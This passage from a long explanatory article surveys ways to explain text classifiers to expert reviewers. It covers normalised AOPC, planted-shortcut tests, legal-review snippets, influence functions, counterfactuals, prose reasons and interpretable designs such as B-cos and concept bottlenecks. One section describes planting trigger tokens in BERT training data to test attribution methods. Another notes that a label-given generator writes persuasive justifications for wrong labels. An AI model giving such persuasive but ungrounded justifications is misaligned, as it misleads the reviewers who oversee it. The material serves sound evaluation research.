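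Testers can also rewrite the text, as Ravuru and Srivastava did in their shortcut tests. One LLM made the edits, a program checked that each edit had removed the pattern, and a second LLM checked that the meaning was the same. The first LLM revised any edit that failed, up to a set number of attempts. A tester could check a highlighted word this way, for example by changing "randomly assigned" to "allocated by chance", which would still leave a normal abstract. A fall in the score would show that the classifier depended on the wording, but a steady score could mean that it recognised random allocation in either form.

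Researchers working on LLMs have tried a gentler form of removal, which blanks each token's vector at random with a probability based on its attribution. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can get a better result simply by giving high attributions to most words, because the test then keeps or removes more of the text. They rescale the attributions so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. Blanked vectors are still unusual inputs, so gentler removal reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it.

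### What counts as a high AOPC

The McMaster results also raise the question of whether an AOPC of 0.22 is good. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, showed that the answer depends on the classifier. They compared two simple models that add up four features with fixed weights:

| Model | Weights of the four features | Comprehensiveness of the exact attributions |
|---|---|---|
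| A | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 |
| B | 0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, because in such a model the weights are the contributions. Model B gets a better result only because it depends mostly on one feature, so its output falls sharply as soon as the tester removes that feature.

Real classifiers differ too. On short reviews, the highest AOPC that any ordering of the words could achieve averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another. Edin and colleagues therefore rescale each result:

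normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

Suppose the AOPC is 0.25 and the lowest possible value is 0.05. If the highest possible value is 0.30, the normalised result is 0.80, which is close to the best that any method could do. If the highest possible value is 0.80, the normalised result is only 0.27.

Trying every ordering is impossible for all but very short texts, so the search keeps only the most promising orderings at each step. It took about ten minutes for a 512-token text on a powerful graphics processor, which is too slow for a reviewer waiting at a screen but manageable for a test on a few hundred documents.

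Normalising rarely changed the ranking of methods on the same classifier, so the gap between SHAP and GPT-4o in the McMaster study probably stands. But without the limits, we can't tell whether 0.22 is close to the best possible result for that classifier. A service that retrains its classifier also can't compare the old and new AOPC directly, because the limits can change even when only the random starting point of training differs. Normalising also doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar texts, because the search for the limits masks words too.

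### Planting a shortcut

All the tests so far lack a known right answer. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* supplies one by planting a shortcut in the training data. The researchers added invented tokens to copies of some film reviews and online comments, and labelled the copies by those tokens alone. One token always made a review negative, and another always made it positive. The copies increased the training data by 20%.

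To check that the classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested it on new texts where only the planted tokens predicted the label. BERT trained on data with the shortcut was right at least 99.7% of the time, while BERT trained on the original data was right half the time, no better than guessing. The planted tokens must therefore have driven the scores, so a faithful explanation method should rank them first.

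The researchers used three datasets and three kinds of shortcut: a single token, a token that counted only if another was present, and a pair of tokens whose order decided the label. The table shows the BERT results, given as the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top.

| Method | Worst of nine tests | Best of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the gradient | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies, unknown-word token | 0.59 | 1.00 |
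| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.27 | 0.99 |
| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.10 | 0.81 |

The simplest method, gradient size, performed best, which is surprising because gradients can shrink towards zero when a classifier is very confident. Gradient size measures how sensitive the score is to each token, but not whether the token raised or lowered it. It could therefore help a developer look for shortcuts, but it would not show a reviewer which words counted against a label.

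The poor results for the padding baseline matter because the McMaster study used padding tokens as its baseline for integrated gradients. Zhou and colleagues note that this baseline scored 11.7% for "sound", although 41.5% of the sampled trials were sound, and that it may exaggerate words associated with sound trials. Their AOPC results don't rule out a problem. AOPC averages over a long ranking, while the planted test checks only the top one or two tokens, so integrated gradients could do well on AOPC and still miss a single decisive word.

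Tests with planted shortcuts also have limits. In most tests on an older type of network, highlighting words by gradient size found only about half of the planted tokens, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to another classifier. The researchers trained each model once and did not test SHAP. An invented token that determines the label is also much simpler than the mixture of evidence behind most scores, and highlighted words cannot show a shortcut based on writing style.

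Even so, an evidence service could run this test before showing reviewers any highlights. It would train a second copy of its classifier on abstracts, some with an invented word planted in them, then count how often SHAP ranked that word first. If SHAP often missed a word that decided the label by itself, the service should not rely on it to reveal subtler reasons. A good result would not prove that SHAP is faithful to the classifier in use.

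## What other kinds of reason can a reviewer be given?

Even when highlighted words are faithful, the reviewer has to work out why they mattered. A tool can instead show her a passage from the document, a similar document that people have labelled, an edit that would change the label, or a reason written in prose.

### Passages

In US litigation, companies must hand over documents that fall within a request from the other side or a regulator. Lawyers call such a document responsive, even if only part of it falls within the request. A forty-page report may qualify because of one paragraph, which is then the obvious thing to show a reviewer. Researchers in this field call such passages snippets.

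*Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review* (Chhatwal, Keeling and colleagues, 2019) used 688,294 documents from a concluded legal matter. Lawyers had labelled every document and marked the passage that justified each "responsive" label. The researchers cut the 23,791 responsive documents with usable marked passages into overlapping snippets and had a model score each snippet. They counted any overlap between a top-scoring snippet and the lawyer's passage as a success.

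They compared a model trained on whole documents with one trained on the marked passages. Both were logistic regression models rather than transformers, and they used word counts, so people can read their weights.

| Snippets shown | Success, trained on marked passages | Success, trained on whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Best one of 50 words | 48% | 44% |
| Best five of 50 words | 79% | 75% |
| Best one of 200 words | 45% | 60% |
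| Best five of 200 words | 88% | 89% |

The marked passages made little difference overall, which is helpful because lawyers' time is expensive. It is less certain that reading snippets would save time. The average responsive document had 970 words, and Chhatwal and colleagues calculated that a lawyer who read only the best four 50-word snippets would skip 720 to 845 of those words. But in 24% of documents, none of the four snippets overlapped with the passage the lawyer had marked.

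Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues (2019), in *A Framework for Explainable Text Classification in Legal Document Review*, returned to the same documents with a stricter rule that required a substantial overlap. They used only the whole-document model, and tried several ways of choosing a snippet. One was to score the snippet by itself. Another was to remove it and measure the relative fall in the document's score:

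(score of document − score without the snippet) / score of document

Leave-one-out can also remove a passage instead of a word. Among documents the model had flagged, the 50-word snippet that scored highest by itself matched the lawyer's passage 33.5% of the time, and the one chosen by removal matched 33.2% of the time. The match rate was 16.3% for snippets chosen by their keywords and 34.0% when all three methods were combined.

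Snippet scores can also find documents that the classifier missed. Mahoney and colleagues trained a model to find emails about protecting manatees among the public emails of former Florida governor Jeb Bush. One email chain scored 34.8 out of 100, below the cut-off of 50, because most of it was about administrative matters. A snippet about boat races in manatee habitat scored 87.0 by itself, and the rest of the chain scored 2.9. A tool could send the reviewer every document with a low overall score and one high-scoring snippet.

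*Explainable Text Classification Techniques in Legal Document Review* (Mahoney, Gronvall and colleagues, 2023) uses no hand-marked passages. A whole-document model scored snippets from the training documents, and the researchers trained a new model to distinguish the high-scoring ones from random snippets of non-responsive documents. An iterative version, which began with 1,000-word snippets and halved their length until it reached 50 words, did no better overall than the simpler version. All the models again used logistic regression.

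The researchers had no marked passages to compare against, so they removed the snippets each model selected and measured the average fall in the document's score. This is much like the comprehensiveness test for highlighted words.

| Legal matter | Fall with the whole-document model's snippets | Fall with the snippet model's snippets | Average tokens removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.47 | 0.70 | 94 and 190 |
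| B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 67 and 97 |
| C | 0.34 | 0.52 | 113 and 218 |

The snippet model looks better for matters A and C, but it also removed about twice as much text, which the researchers acknowledge partly explains the larger falls. In matter B, the original classifier was less accurate, so it probably supplied worse training snippets.

A firm that uses a transformer would have to repeat these tests, because an encoder may score a paragraph differently without the surrounding text. A more serious gap is that all three studies looked for explanations only in documents that were actually responsive, so they don't show what a lawyer would see when the classifier wrongly flagged a document.

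The rule behind the label also determines what a passage can prove. One responsive snippet is enough to show that a document is responsive, but an irrelevant snippet doesn't show that it is unresponsive, because the relevant paragraph may be elsewhere. The trial in the knee-pain abstract is sound only if it meets all of McMaster's criteria, so no single sentence can show that it is sound, but a sentence reporting that half the participants dropped out would show that it isn't.

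### Similar cases

Doctors often justify a treatment by citing earlier patients, and *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) describes a similar explanation for neural networks. The classifier has already turned each document into a summary vector, so a program can compare the new document's vector with those of the training documents and show the reviewer the closest documents with their labels.

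Suppose the nearest neighbours of the knee-pain abstract are three sound trials of supervised exercise. The reviewer can open them and confirm that they are sound, but their low dropout rates don't show how many participants dropped out of the new trial. The reviewer can learn more from what the neighbours have in common. If they share a topic but not a study design, the classifier may be relying on topic, and highlighted words can easily fail to reveal this.

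Nearest neighbours could have helped the charity's lawyer too. For her client's low-scoring file, they would probably have been inadmissible cases that opened with the same sentence about legal representation. After reading two or three, she would have noticed that the court had rejected them on formal grounds.

However, documents that the model places close together may not look similar to an expert. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) show this with an image classifier that distinguishes butterflies from moths accurately but retrieves neighbours that look quite different to people. They warn that using a separate model to find more convincing neighbours would be persuasion instead of justification, because those neighbours would no longer reflect how the classifier reached its label.

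One study trained a single model on both the labels and people's judgements of which images look alike. When lay participants saw the nearest examples chosen by this model, they classified chest X-rays with 79.1% accuracy, 15.3% higher than with an ordinary classifier's examples. No participants classified text, and none of those who read X-rays were doctors. The display is still worth copying because it showed the nearest example from each class and withheld the model's label, so participants saw evidence for both answers.

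A text tool can also explain its matches. *Enhancing Text Corpus Exploration with Post Hoc Explanations and Comparative Design* (Gleicher, Leppenan and Bai, 2024) presents a system that shows researchers why it treats two documents as similar. A similar tool could show a trial reviewer whether a match came from the word "blind" or the word "knee".

A neighbour resembles the new document, but it may have had little effect on the classifier's training. Influence functions estimate that effect. Koh and Liang brought them to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). In principle, one could delete a training document *z*, retrain the classifier and see how its output for the new document *x* changes. Doing this for every training document would take far too long, so the method approximates the result:

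influence of z on x = ∇L(x)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the prediction error on *z* with respect to the model's parameters. ∇L(x) is the corresponding gradient for the new document *x*, with the model's own label treated as correct. The matrix *H* describes how the gradients change as the parameters change, and its inverse converts a gradient into an estimate of how retraining would change the parameters. A positive result means the model would be less confident in its label for *x* if it had been trained without *z*.

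*Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) tested this on BERT with 10,000 training examples. The researchers removed the 10% with the highest positive influence and retrained the model. On film reviews, the model's confidence in its original predictions fell by 6.0 points, compared with 1.7 points after removing a random 10%. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, confidence fell by 11.6 points, while random removal hardly changed it.

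In one of their examples, BERT correctly predicted that "The secretary encouraged the manager" follows from "The manager was encouraged by the secretary". The training examples that most supported this prediction were mostly pairs of sentences that shared nearly all their words, such as "Because you're having fun" paired with itself. This suggests that BERT was relying on the overlap in words between the two sentences, which highlighting individual words can't show.

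The method is slow, taking about ten minutes per document on the graphics card they used. It also tends to favour odd training documents, because documents the model fits badly have more influence. *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) found that the usual ways of choosing a few influential examples often did worse than choosing at random. It measured how well the chosen examples' gradients could reproduce the gradient of the text being explained. The top-ranked examples are often outliers that influence everything, or near-copies of each other.

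Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, trained language models with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact, and checked whether influence functions pointed to those sentences. The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but didn't always contain the pattern or fact. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions performed relatively poorly across several tasks. These three studies are about models that generate text, so the BERT results are a better guide for a classifier. A service should still repeat the removal test before showing reviewers any "influential" documents. It should also check that it is allowed to show them, since a law firm's training documents could belong to another client.

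### Edits that change the label

A counterfactual explanation shows the smallest edit that would change a document's label. A program can find this edit for a word-count classifier by removing the words that contributed most to the label, one at a time, until the label changes. For an encoder, the program has to search for the edit because each word's effect depends on the other words.

Suppose changing "usual care" to "standard care" in both places lowers the knee-pain abstract's score from 0.83 to 0.46, which changes its label to "not sound". The two phrases mean the same thing, so the reviewer can see that the classifier is responding to wording that shouldn't matter. If deleting "randomly" had changed the label instead, she would have less reason to worry.

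The program has to run the classifier on the edited text to see whether the label changes. The result is therefore a fact about the classifier, although other small edits might change the label too. This also depends on the threshold, so a tool should show the scores before and after the edit as well as the labels.

LLMs can write the edits. *FitCF* (2025) gives an LLM the text, its label and the words that seem to have led to that label, and asks for minimal changes that would produce a different label. *iFlip* (2026) judges the results by how often the label changes, how close the edited text stays to the original in meaning, and how fluent it is, which it measures by how predictable the text is to another language model. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) also measures closeness by counting edits:

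closeness = 1 − (number of edits / length of the longer text)

Counted in words, changing "usual" to "standard" twice in the 30-word abstract gives 1 − 2/30 = 0.93.

Unnatural edits can mislead the reviewer. As in the tests of highlighted words, deleting words can change the label just by garbling the text, and the reviewer would wrongly conclude that the missing words were decisive. Fluent edits can also be misleading if they include unnecessary changes. If an LLM changed "randomly assigned" to "invited" and also dropped "blind", the reviewer couldn't tell which change mattered. The tool could undo each change in turn and show her only those needed for the new label.

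The 2026 study also measures how many edits fall on words that people marked as evidence. This penalises edits that expose a shortcut, such as the "usual care" edit, just as judging highlights by their agreement with people penalises highlights that expose one.

### Written reasons

Prose explanations are the easiest kind to read, and they no longer take much work to produce. In *A Multi-Task Text Classification Pipeline with Natural Language Explanations for Greek Tweets*, Mylonas, Stylianou and colleagues (2025) used a BERT model to label tweets and a separate text generator to explain the labels. The generator received only the tweet and the predicted label. It was trained on explanations written by an LLM, which had also been given each label and asked to justify it.

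Fifteen people with technical backgrounds rated the explanations from 1 to 10. They rated plausibility by how convincingly an explanation supported the label, whether or not the label was correct. The average was 8.2 for tweets labelled offensive or not offensive. They also rated how strongly each explanation supported some other label, and the researchers treated a low rating as good. A generator could therefore get excellent ratings by producing persuasive explanations for wrong labels.

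This could happen with the knee-pain abstract. Given the label "sound", a generator might write, "The trial assigned participants at random and the assessors were blind to group." Given "not sound", it might write, "The abstract does not report dropouts and gives results for only one time point." All of these statements are true. Most documents contain some evidence on each side, so a generator that starts from the label can usually find something to support it. The generator also has no information about what the classifier used, so its prose can't reveal a shortcut.

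Giving the generator evidence from the classifier should help. Zainab, Khan and colleagues (2026) did this for a system that identifies sensitive documents in *A Channel-Boosted Multi-Agent System with Iterative Consultation for Document Sensitivity Classification*. They trained and tested it on 16,000 published US diplomatic cables that officials had classified. The system combines BERT with RoBERTa, reads the beginning and end of each cable, and uses further components to check some long documents. It found 93.5% of the sensitive cables.

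To explain a label, the system collects three kinds of evidence: keywords associated with sensitive cables, LIME attributions and SHAP attributions. It then gives this evidence, the cable's text and the label to Phi-3-mini, a small language model, which writes a justification. Zainab and colleagues rejected gradient-based attributions because BERT runs twice on each document, once on the beginning and once on the end, and standard tools would mix up the two runs. LIME and SHAP avoid this problem because they need only the system's inputs and outputs, but they take hundreds of runs per document. The researchers therefore demonstrated the explanations on only ten cables.

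They had not measured whether the prose was faithful to the classifier or useful to reviewers, and they advise treating it as a diagnostic aid. This caution is sensible, because Phi-3-mini is given the label and the full text as well as the evidence, so it can add reasons that are not in the evidence.

That could go wrong with cables like these. Many originally contained marks such as "(S)" for secret. A word-count classifier was 99% accurate with those marks and other leftover labels in the text, and 86% accurate after the researchers removed them. If they had left the marks in, LIME might have highlighted "(S)", but a language model asked to justify the label "sensitive" could easily have written about delicate negotiations instead, and in that case the reviewer would have learned more from the raw highlights.

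A simple test is to give the language model the opposite label and see whether its explanation is just as convincing. If it is, the explanation can't help a reviewer spot errors. Another test is to give the model evidence from a different document. If the explanation hardly changes, it isn't based on the evidence.

### Which of these can an expert check?

| Form | Faithfulness | What the expert has to read | What she can verify in the document |
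|---|---|---|---|
| Passage | Testable by removing the passage and scoring the rest | Often 50 to 200 words | Whether the passage supports the label |
| Similar case | Reflects the model only if it comes from the model's own vectors or gradients | At least one more document | Whether the two documents are alike, but not whether the likeness affected the score |
| Counterfactual | Correct for that edit, but silent about other causes | A few changed words | Whether the edit is natural and ought to matter |
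| Written reason | Unknown unless someone tests it | A sentence or two, plus the text it refers to | Whether its facts are true, but not whether the classifier used them |

None of these studies timed all four forms, and a short explanation doesn't always save time. In *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2021), 200 lay participants judged from plot summaries whether a classifier had assigned the right genres to films. In some conditions, they could highlight the sentences that scored highest for a genre. Participants took about 45 seconds per summary with or without the highlighting.

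For a reviewer who is responsible for the decision, a passage from the text is usually the best starting point, because she can judge it with her own expertise. Counterfactuals are a good addition when she suspects that the classifier is relying on a shortcut. If an institution also wants a prose explanation, the tool should link each statement to the sentence it is based on and show how the score changes when that sentence is removed.

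## Does making a text classifier explainable cost accuracy?

Every explanation described so far is added to a classifier that people can't read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that when a decision has serious consequences, institutions should instead choose a classifier that people can read.

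Rudin objects that an explanation computed afterwards can't match the model everywhere. If it did, it would be an equivalent model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

She also calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. Some US courts use COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts from more than 130 factors whether someone will be arrested again. On data from one Florida county, a model with three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences made errors at similar rates to COMPAS. A short model also gives people fewer chances to make clerical mistakes. If 1% of the entries on a 130-item form are wrong, nearly three-quarters of the forms contain at least one error.

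Rudin suspects that accurate, readable models often exist, because many different models usually fit a limited dataset about equally well, and a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. She suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations to report how accurate readable models are on the same task.

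Rudin's claim about accuracy is strongest for tables whose columns mean something by themselves, such as age or number of arrests. Text has no such columns, and word counts are a poor substitute because "not" can reverse the effect of "randomised". For images, where neural networks are much more accurate than simple models, Rudin recommends networks with parts that people can interpret. Whether text is more like tables or images in this respect has to be tested.

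### BERT and logistic regression in document review

Yang, MacAvaney and colleagues (2021), in *Goldilocks*, ran such a test on technology-assisted review, in which software repeatedly retrains a classifier on reviewers' labels and chooses what they read next. Each simulated review began with one relevant document and continued for 20 rounds of 200 documents, using existing labels instead of human reviewers. The software chose either the highest-scoring documents or those it was least certain about.

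The researchers compared BERT with logistic regression on word counts, using 160,833 news stories with 45 categories and 137,062 of the Jeb Bush emails with 44 topics. Before the reviews began, they trained BERT to predict hidden words in the unlabelled collection. The table shows results after five passes through the collection, the number that worked best overall on the news stories.

| Collection and documents chosen | R-precision, logistic regression | R-precision, BERT | Relative cost of BERT, equal prices | Relative cost of BERT, dear training documents |
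|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, highest scores | 0.788 | 0.756 | 1.17 | 0.98 |
| News, least certain | 0.760 | 0.784 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Emails, highest scores | 0.904 | 0.810 | 3.26 | 1.58 |
| Emails, least certain | 0.857 | 0.813 | 2.67 | 1.32 |

R-precision measures how well a classifier ranks documents. If a collection has 500 relevant documents, R-precision is the share of the 500 top-ranked documents that are relevant. Cost is the number of documents people must read, including those used for training, to find 80% of the relevant ones. A relative cost of 0.84 means that BERT's cost was 16% lower than logistic regression's. The last column counts each training document as ten, since labeling might cost more if senior lawyers do it.

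Yang and colleagues report that BERT reduced review costs by 10% to 15% on the news stories when the software chose documents whose classification was uncertain. With this selection method, BERT saved 11% to 16% when training documents cost more to review than others, regardless of how many passes of preliminary training it had. When all documents cost the same, it saved 11% after five passes and 5% after ten, but nothing after two or fewer. When the software chose the highest-scoring documents instead, BERT saved 2% at best and usually increased costs.

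On the emails, logistic regression was better in every setting. Many of these differences, including the tripled cost, are not statistically significant. The tripling is also an average of ratios, so a few topics where logistic regression's cost was very low may have inflated it.

Yang and colleagues attribute the contrast to how closely each collection resembles the books and Wikipedia articles from which BERT learned its general patterns. Professional news is similar to that text. The emails vary greatly in style and mention many Florida people and places that probably appeared in it rarely. Topic difficulty may also have contributed. Among the news categories, BERT cut costs by 20% to 40% in some of the harder groups but raised them by as much as 89% in an easy one. Logistic regression already did well on the email topics, with an R-precision of 0.904, so BERT had little room to improve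 on it.

Document review also gives BERT less opportunity to benefit from its general knowledge of language. The classifier only has to rank the collection that its labels come from, and the firm discards it when the case ends. A hospital's classifier has to handle new documents for years, so general knowledge of language should help it more. Speed also favors logistic regression, which took under half a minute on an ordinary processor in a simulated review, while BERT took about 18 hours on a graphics processor.

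Results from newer models have not settled the question. In 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that a generative AI tool found 88% of the relevant documents in a collection about the opioid industry, compared with 64% for an older machine-learning process. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, showed that the comparison was uneven. A document found by the older process counted only if contract lawyers also judged it relevant, while the AI tool's choices counted without that check. When the same check was applied to both, the older process found 64% and the AI tool 59.5%.

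Cormack and Grossman also trained a decade-old method of their own on 2,000 of the lawyers' labels, and it roughly matched the AI tool. They have a stake in that result, which is based on 73 relevant documents from a single case. Still, the result gives a firm reason to test a cheap classifier before assuming the newest one is more accurate.

### Can anyone read a linear model?

Logistic regression meets Rudin's objection to opaque models only if people can read it. Its explanations are faithful because each word's contribution is exact. But a text model can have thousands of weights, and Rudin cites research showing that people can keep only about five to nine things in mind at once. Nobody could read the 5,000 phrases in the employment tribunal classifier and predict how it would classify a new case.

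The decision on one document is easier to explain, since only the words in it count and a tool can list the ten largest contributions. But that list may mislead. If the top ten add up to +1.4 and another 120 words add up to −1.6, the reviewer sees strong evidence for a label that the classifier rejected. When "randomised" and "randomly" usually appear together, training may also divide the credit between them almost arbitrarily, so their individual weights can be odd.

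Rudin's preferred models are short because the developer penalises length. Training minimises

share of training documents misclassified + λ · (number of terms)

With λ = 0.01, a term stays only if it lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. This suits a form with a few strong factors. In text, the evidence is usually spread over many words that each appear in few documents, so hardly any would meet this threshold. A classifier that uses only ten words would be readable but probably inaccurate for most tasks.

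A reviewer can check any single contribution in a linear text model, but can't understand the whole model. Other developers have kept the encoder and made part of its calculation readable.

### Classifying from a selected passage

Some models select a passage from a document and compute the label's logit from that passage alone. The lawyers' snippets, by contrast, came from a search after classification.

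Cadigan, Freitag and Yeh (2026), in *MIL-BERT*, usually cut a document into overlapping passages of 256 tokens, each starting 64 tokens after the one before. RoBERTa turns every passage into a vector, and a linear layer gives each passage a number for each label. In the main version, a label's logit is the highest number that any passage receives:

logit for label k = max_i (w_k · h_i + b_k)

Here h_i is the vector for passage *i*, and w_k and b_k are the weights and constant for label *k*. If three passages of a report receive scores of −2.1, 3.4 and 0.2 for "responsive", the logit is 3.4, and it would still be 3.4 without the other two passages.

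Training on long documents normally takes a lot of memory because the software stores intermediate results for every passage. MIL-BERT first finds the winning passages without storing these results, then reruns only those passages to adjust the model, so it can train on texts of nearly a million tokens.

The design suits labels that one passage can justify, such as "responsive". It works poorly for the knee-pain abstract because the whole abstract fits into one passage, so the reviewer would learn nothing from seeing it selected. The main version also can't combine a statement about random allocation on page 2 with one about dropouts on page 9.

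Even in a long document, the model shows which passage mattered but not why. Cadigan and colleagues used integrated gradients to highlight words within a selected passage, which reintroduces after-the-fact attribution within that passage. *B-cos LM* (Wang, Rao and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar criticism of designs in which one network selects the text and another classifies it, because both networks remain opaque.

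### Attributions that add up exactly

Wang and colleagues changed the arithmetic inside BERT instead. For any particular text, an ordinary network's output is approximately

f(x) = W(x) · x + b(x)

where the weights W(x) and the constant b(x) both depend on the text. The constant belongs to no word, so attributions based on the weights alone leave part of the output unexplained.

A B-cos model has no constants. It also replaces the usual multiplication of an input *x* by weights *w* with

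ŵ · x · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

where ŵ is *w* scaled to length 1. The cosine is 1 when the input points in the same direction as the weights, and 0 when the two are at right angles. With B = 1.5, the value Wang and colleagues used, a cosine of 0.81 keeps 90% of the output and a cosine of 0.04 keeps only 20%. Weak matches therefore count for little, which makes the highlights less cluttered.

Without constants, the layers multiply out to a single set of weights for each text. A token's contribution is its vector multiplied by its weights, and the contributions add up exactly to the label's logit. Wang and colleagues made these changes to a pre-trained BERT and then fine-tuned it on labelled documents, so a developer doesn't have to train such a model from scratch.

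The built-in attributions did well on comprehensiveness, a measure based on removing the highlighted words. On film reviews they scored 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the best method applied to an ordinary BERT. Classifiers have different limits on this measure, so it is fairer to compare methods within the B-cos model, where LIME scored 0.70.

Even when the words' contributions add up exactly to the output, they don't fully explain it, because the weights depend on the whole text. In "This was not a randomised trial", the contribution of "randomised" already reflects the word "not". Subtracting that contribution would not give the output for the sentence without "randomised". The reviewer also can't see how the network arrived at the weights.

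The conversion can also make a model rely more on shortcuts. People labelled 49% of the test posts containing the word "black" as toxic. An ordinary BERT labelled 53% of the same posts as toxic, the B-cos model labelled 57%, and a version with B = 2.5 labelled 74%. The highlights might help a developer notice the problem, but the people who wrote the posts would be worse off until someone fixed it.

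### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck predicts a list of named concepts from the document, then computes the label from those predictions alone. In the original design, people label the training documents for each concept as well as for the final outcome, and training reduces the errors in both. The last step is often a weighted sum. For the knee-pain abstract, an invented bottleneck based on three of McMaster's criteria might calculate:

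| Concept | Predicted value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants allocated at random | 0.95 | 2.0 | 1.90 |
| Main outcome measured for at least 80% | 0.50 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| An outcome that matters clinically | 0.90 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Constant | – | – | −3.00 |
| Logit for "sound" | – | – | 0.80 |

A logit of 0.80 gives a score of 0.69. The reviewer can see that the model is unsure about dropouts, which the abstract doesn't mention. If she opens the article and finds that a third of the participants dropped out, she can set the dropout value to 0, and the score falls to 0.45. She couldn't correct a mistake this way if the explanation only highlighted words.

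Labelling every concept takes a lot of work, so *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses software to find the concepts. The method starts with a language model whose parameters stay fixed. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks the model's vectors down into a large pool of patterns, only a few of which are active in any text. An opaque classifier trained on the same vectors acts as a teacher. In each round, the software finds the texts where the bottleneck's output differs most from the teacher's and adds the pattern that best accounts for the difference.

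The result is a bottleneck with about 100 concepts, few enough for a person to review. But the concepts start without names, and the names added later may not fit. In one test, an LLM described each concept from the texts that activated it most, and another LLM used the description to predict how active the concept would be in new texts. The correlation between predicted and actual activity averaged about 0.5. The bottleneck also copies the teacher's shortcuts. Stammer and colleagues argue that a short list should make these shortcuts easier to spot, which is plausible if the names are accurate.

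### How much accuracy the designs lose

The table shows differences in percentage points, using accuracy for every task except EU laws, where the measure is a form of F1.

| Model | Task | Difference | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIL-BERT | Newsgroup topics | +0.5 | BERT in an earlier study |
| MIL-BERT | Subjects of EU laws | −3.9 | BERT in an earlier study |
| B-cos BERT | News topics, hate speech | About −1 | Ordinary BERT |
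| B-cos BERT | Film reviews | −4.2 | Ordinary BERT |
| ANYBOTTLE | News topics | −0.2 | Its teacher |
| ANYBOTTLE | Roles of sentences in medical abstracts | −0.02 | Its teacher |

The B-cos comparison is the best controlled, because both models started from the same BERT and used the same training settings. Training the B-cos model for 20 extra passes over unlabelled text reduced the accuracy loss on film reviews to 2.3 points.

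MIL-BERT uses a larger encoder than the BERT model it is compared with, so the selection step may lower accuracy by more than the table shows. For the EU laws, which have 4,271 possible labels, Cadigan and colleagues also had to shorten the passages to 64 tokens to save memory. On long news articles labelled as partisan or not, MIL-BERT was 0.3 points more accurate than BERT but 3.4 points less accurate than Longformer, an encoder built for longer texts.

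ANYBOTTLE loses very little accuracy compared with a teacher model that uses the same fixed language model. A fully fine-tuned encoder might be more accurate than both, so these figures don't show how much accuracy an institution would lose by replacing such an encoder with ANYBOTTLE.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a text generator that routes its predictions through about 33,000 concepts plus an unnamed channel for everything else. Its average benchmark result was within about 10% of that of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In smaller experiments, the performance lost by adding concepts stayed roughly fixed as the models grew. These are the developer's own results for a general language model, and they don't show how well a classifier built this way would screen abstracts.

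At McMaster, a four-point loss in accuracy would mean 40 more wrong labels for every 1,000 abstracts. The readable model would make up for this only if its explanations led reviewers to correct at least 40 more errors than they otherwise would. If the loss were 0.2 points, they would have to correct at least two more.

### How information gets past the named concepts

A small loss in accuracy is good news only if the concepts measure what they are named for. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes leakage as predicted concept values that carry more information than the probability that the concept is present. Suppose the phrase "usual care" is a shortcut for predicting the label "sound", and no concept covers it. The bottleneck could give the concept "allocated at random" a value of 0.95 when the phrase appears and 0.85 when it doesn't. A reviewer would read both values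 as "almost certainly randomised", but with a weight of 2.0 the higher value adds an extra 0.2 to the logit, so the shortcut's effect appears in the explanation as evidence of randomisation.

Leakage doesn't directly lower accuracy, so ordinary validation can easily miss it. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) proposes training two simple classifiers to predict the final label, one from people's concept labels and the other from the bottleneck's predicted values. If the second classifier is more accurate, the predicted values must contain something besides the concepts. The test needs human concept labels, and bottlenecks like ANYBOTTLE are designed to work without them.

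*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one remedy for leakage, which is to round each concept to yes or no before predicting the label. Rounding removes the difference between 0.95 and 0.85, but some leakage can remain because the model can still output a "yes" that the text doesn't justify. Rounding may also mean that the model needs more concepts to reach the same accuracy, since Stammer and colleagues found this was usually true of a bottleneck with discrete concept values.

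In some bottlenecks the concepts hardly matter at all. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave image classifiers random strings of letters as "concepts", and they were still more than 85% accurate at sorting pictures into 100 classes. These classifiers compute the concepts from the image's vector f(x) with one set of weights, W_c, and the label from the concepts with another, W_f. The two steps collapse into one:

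W_f · W_c · f(x) = W · f(x)

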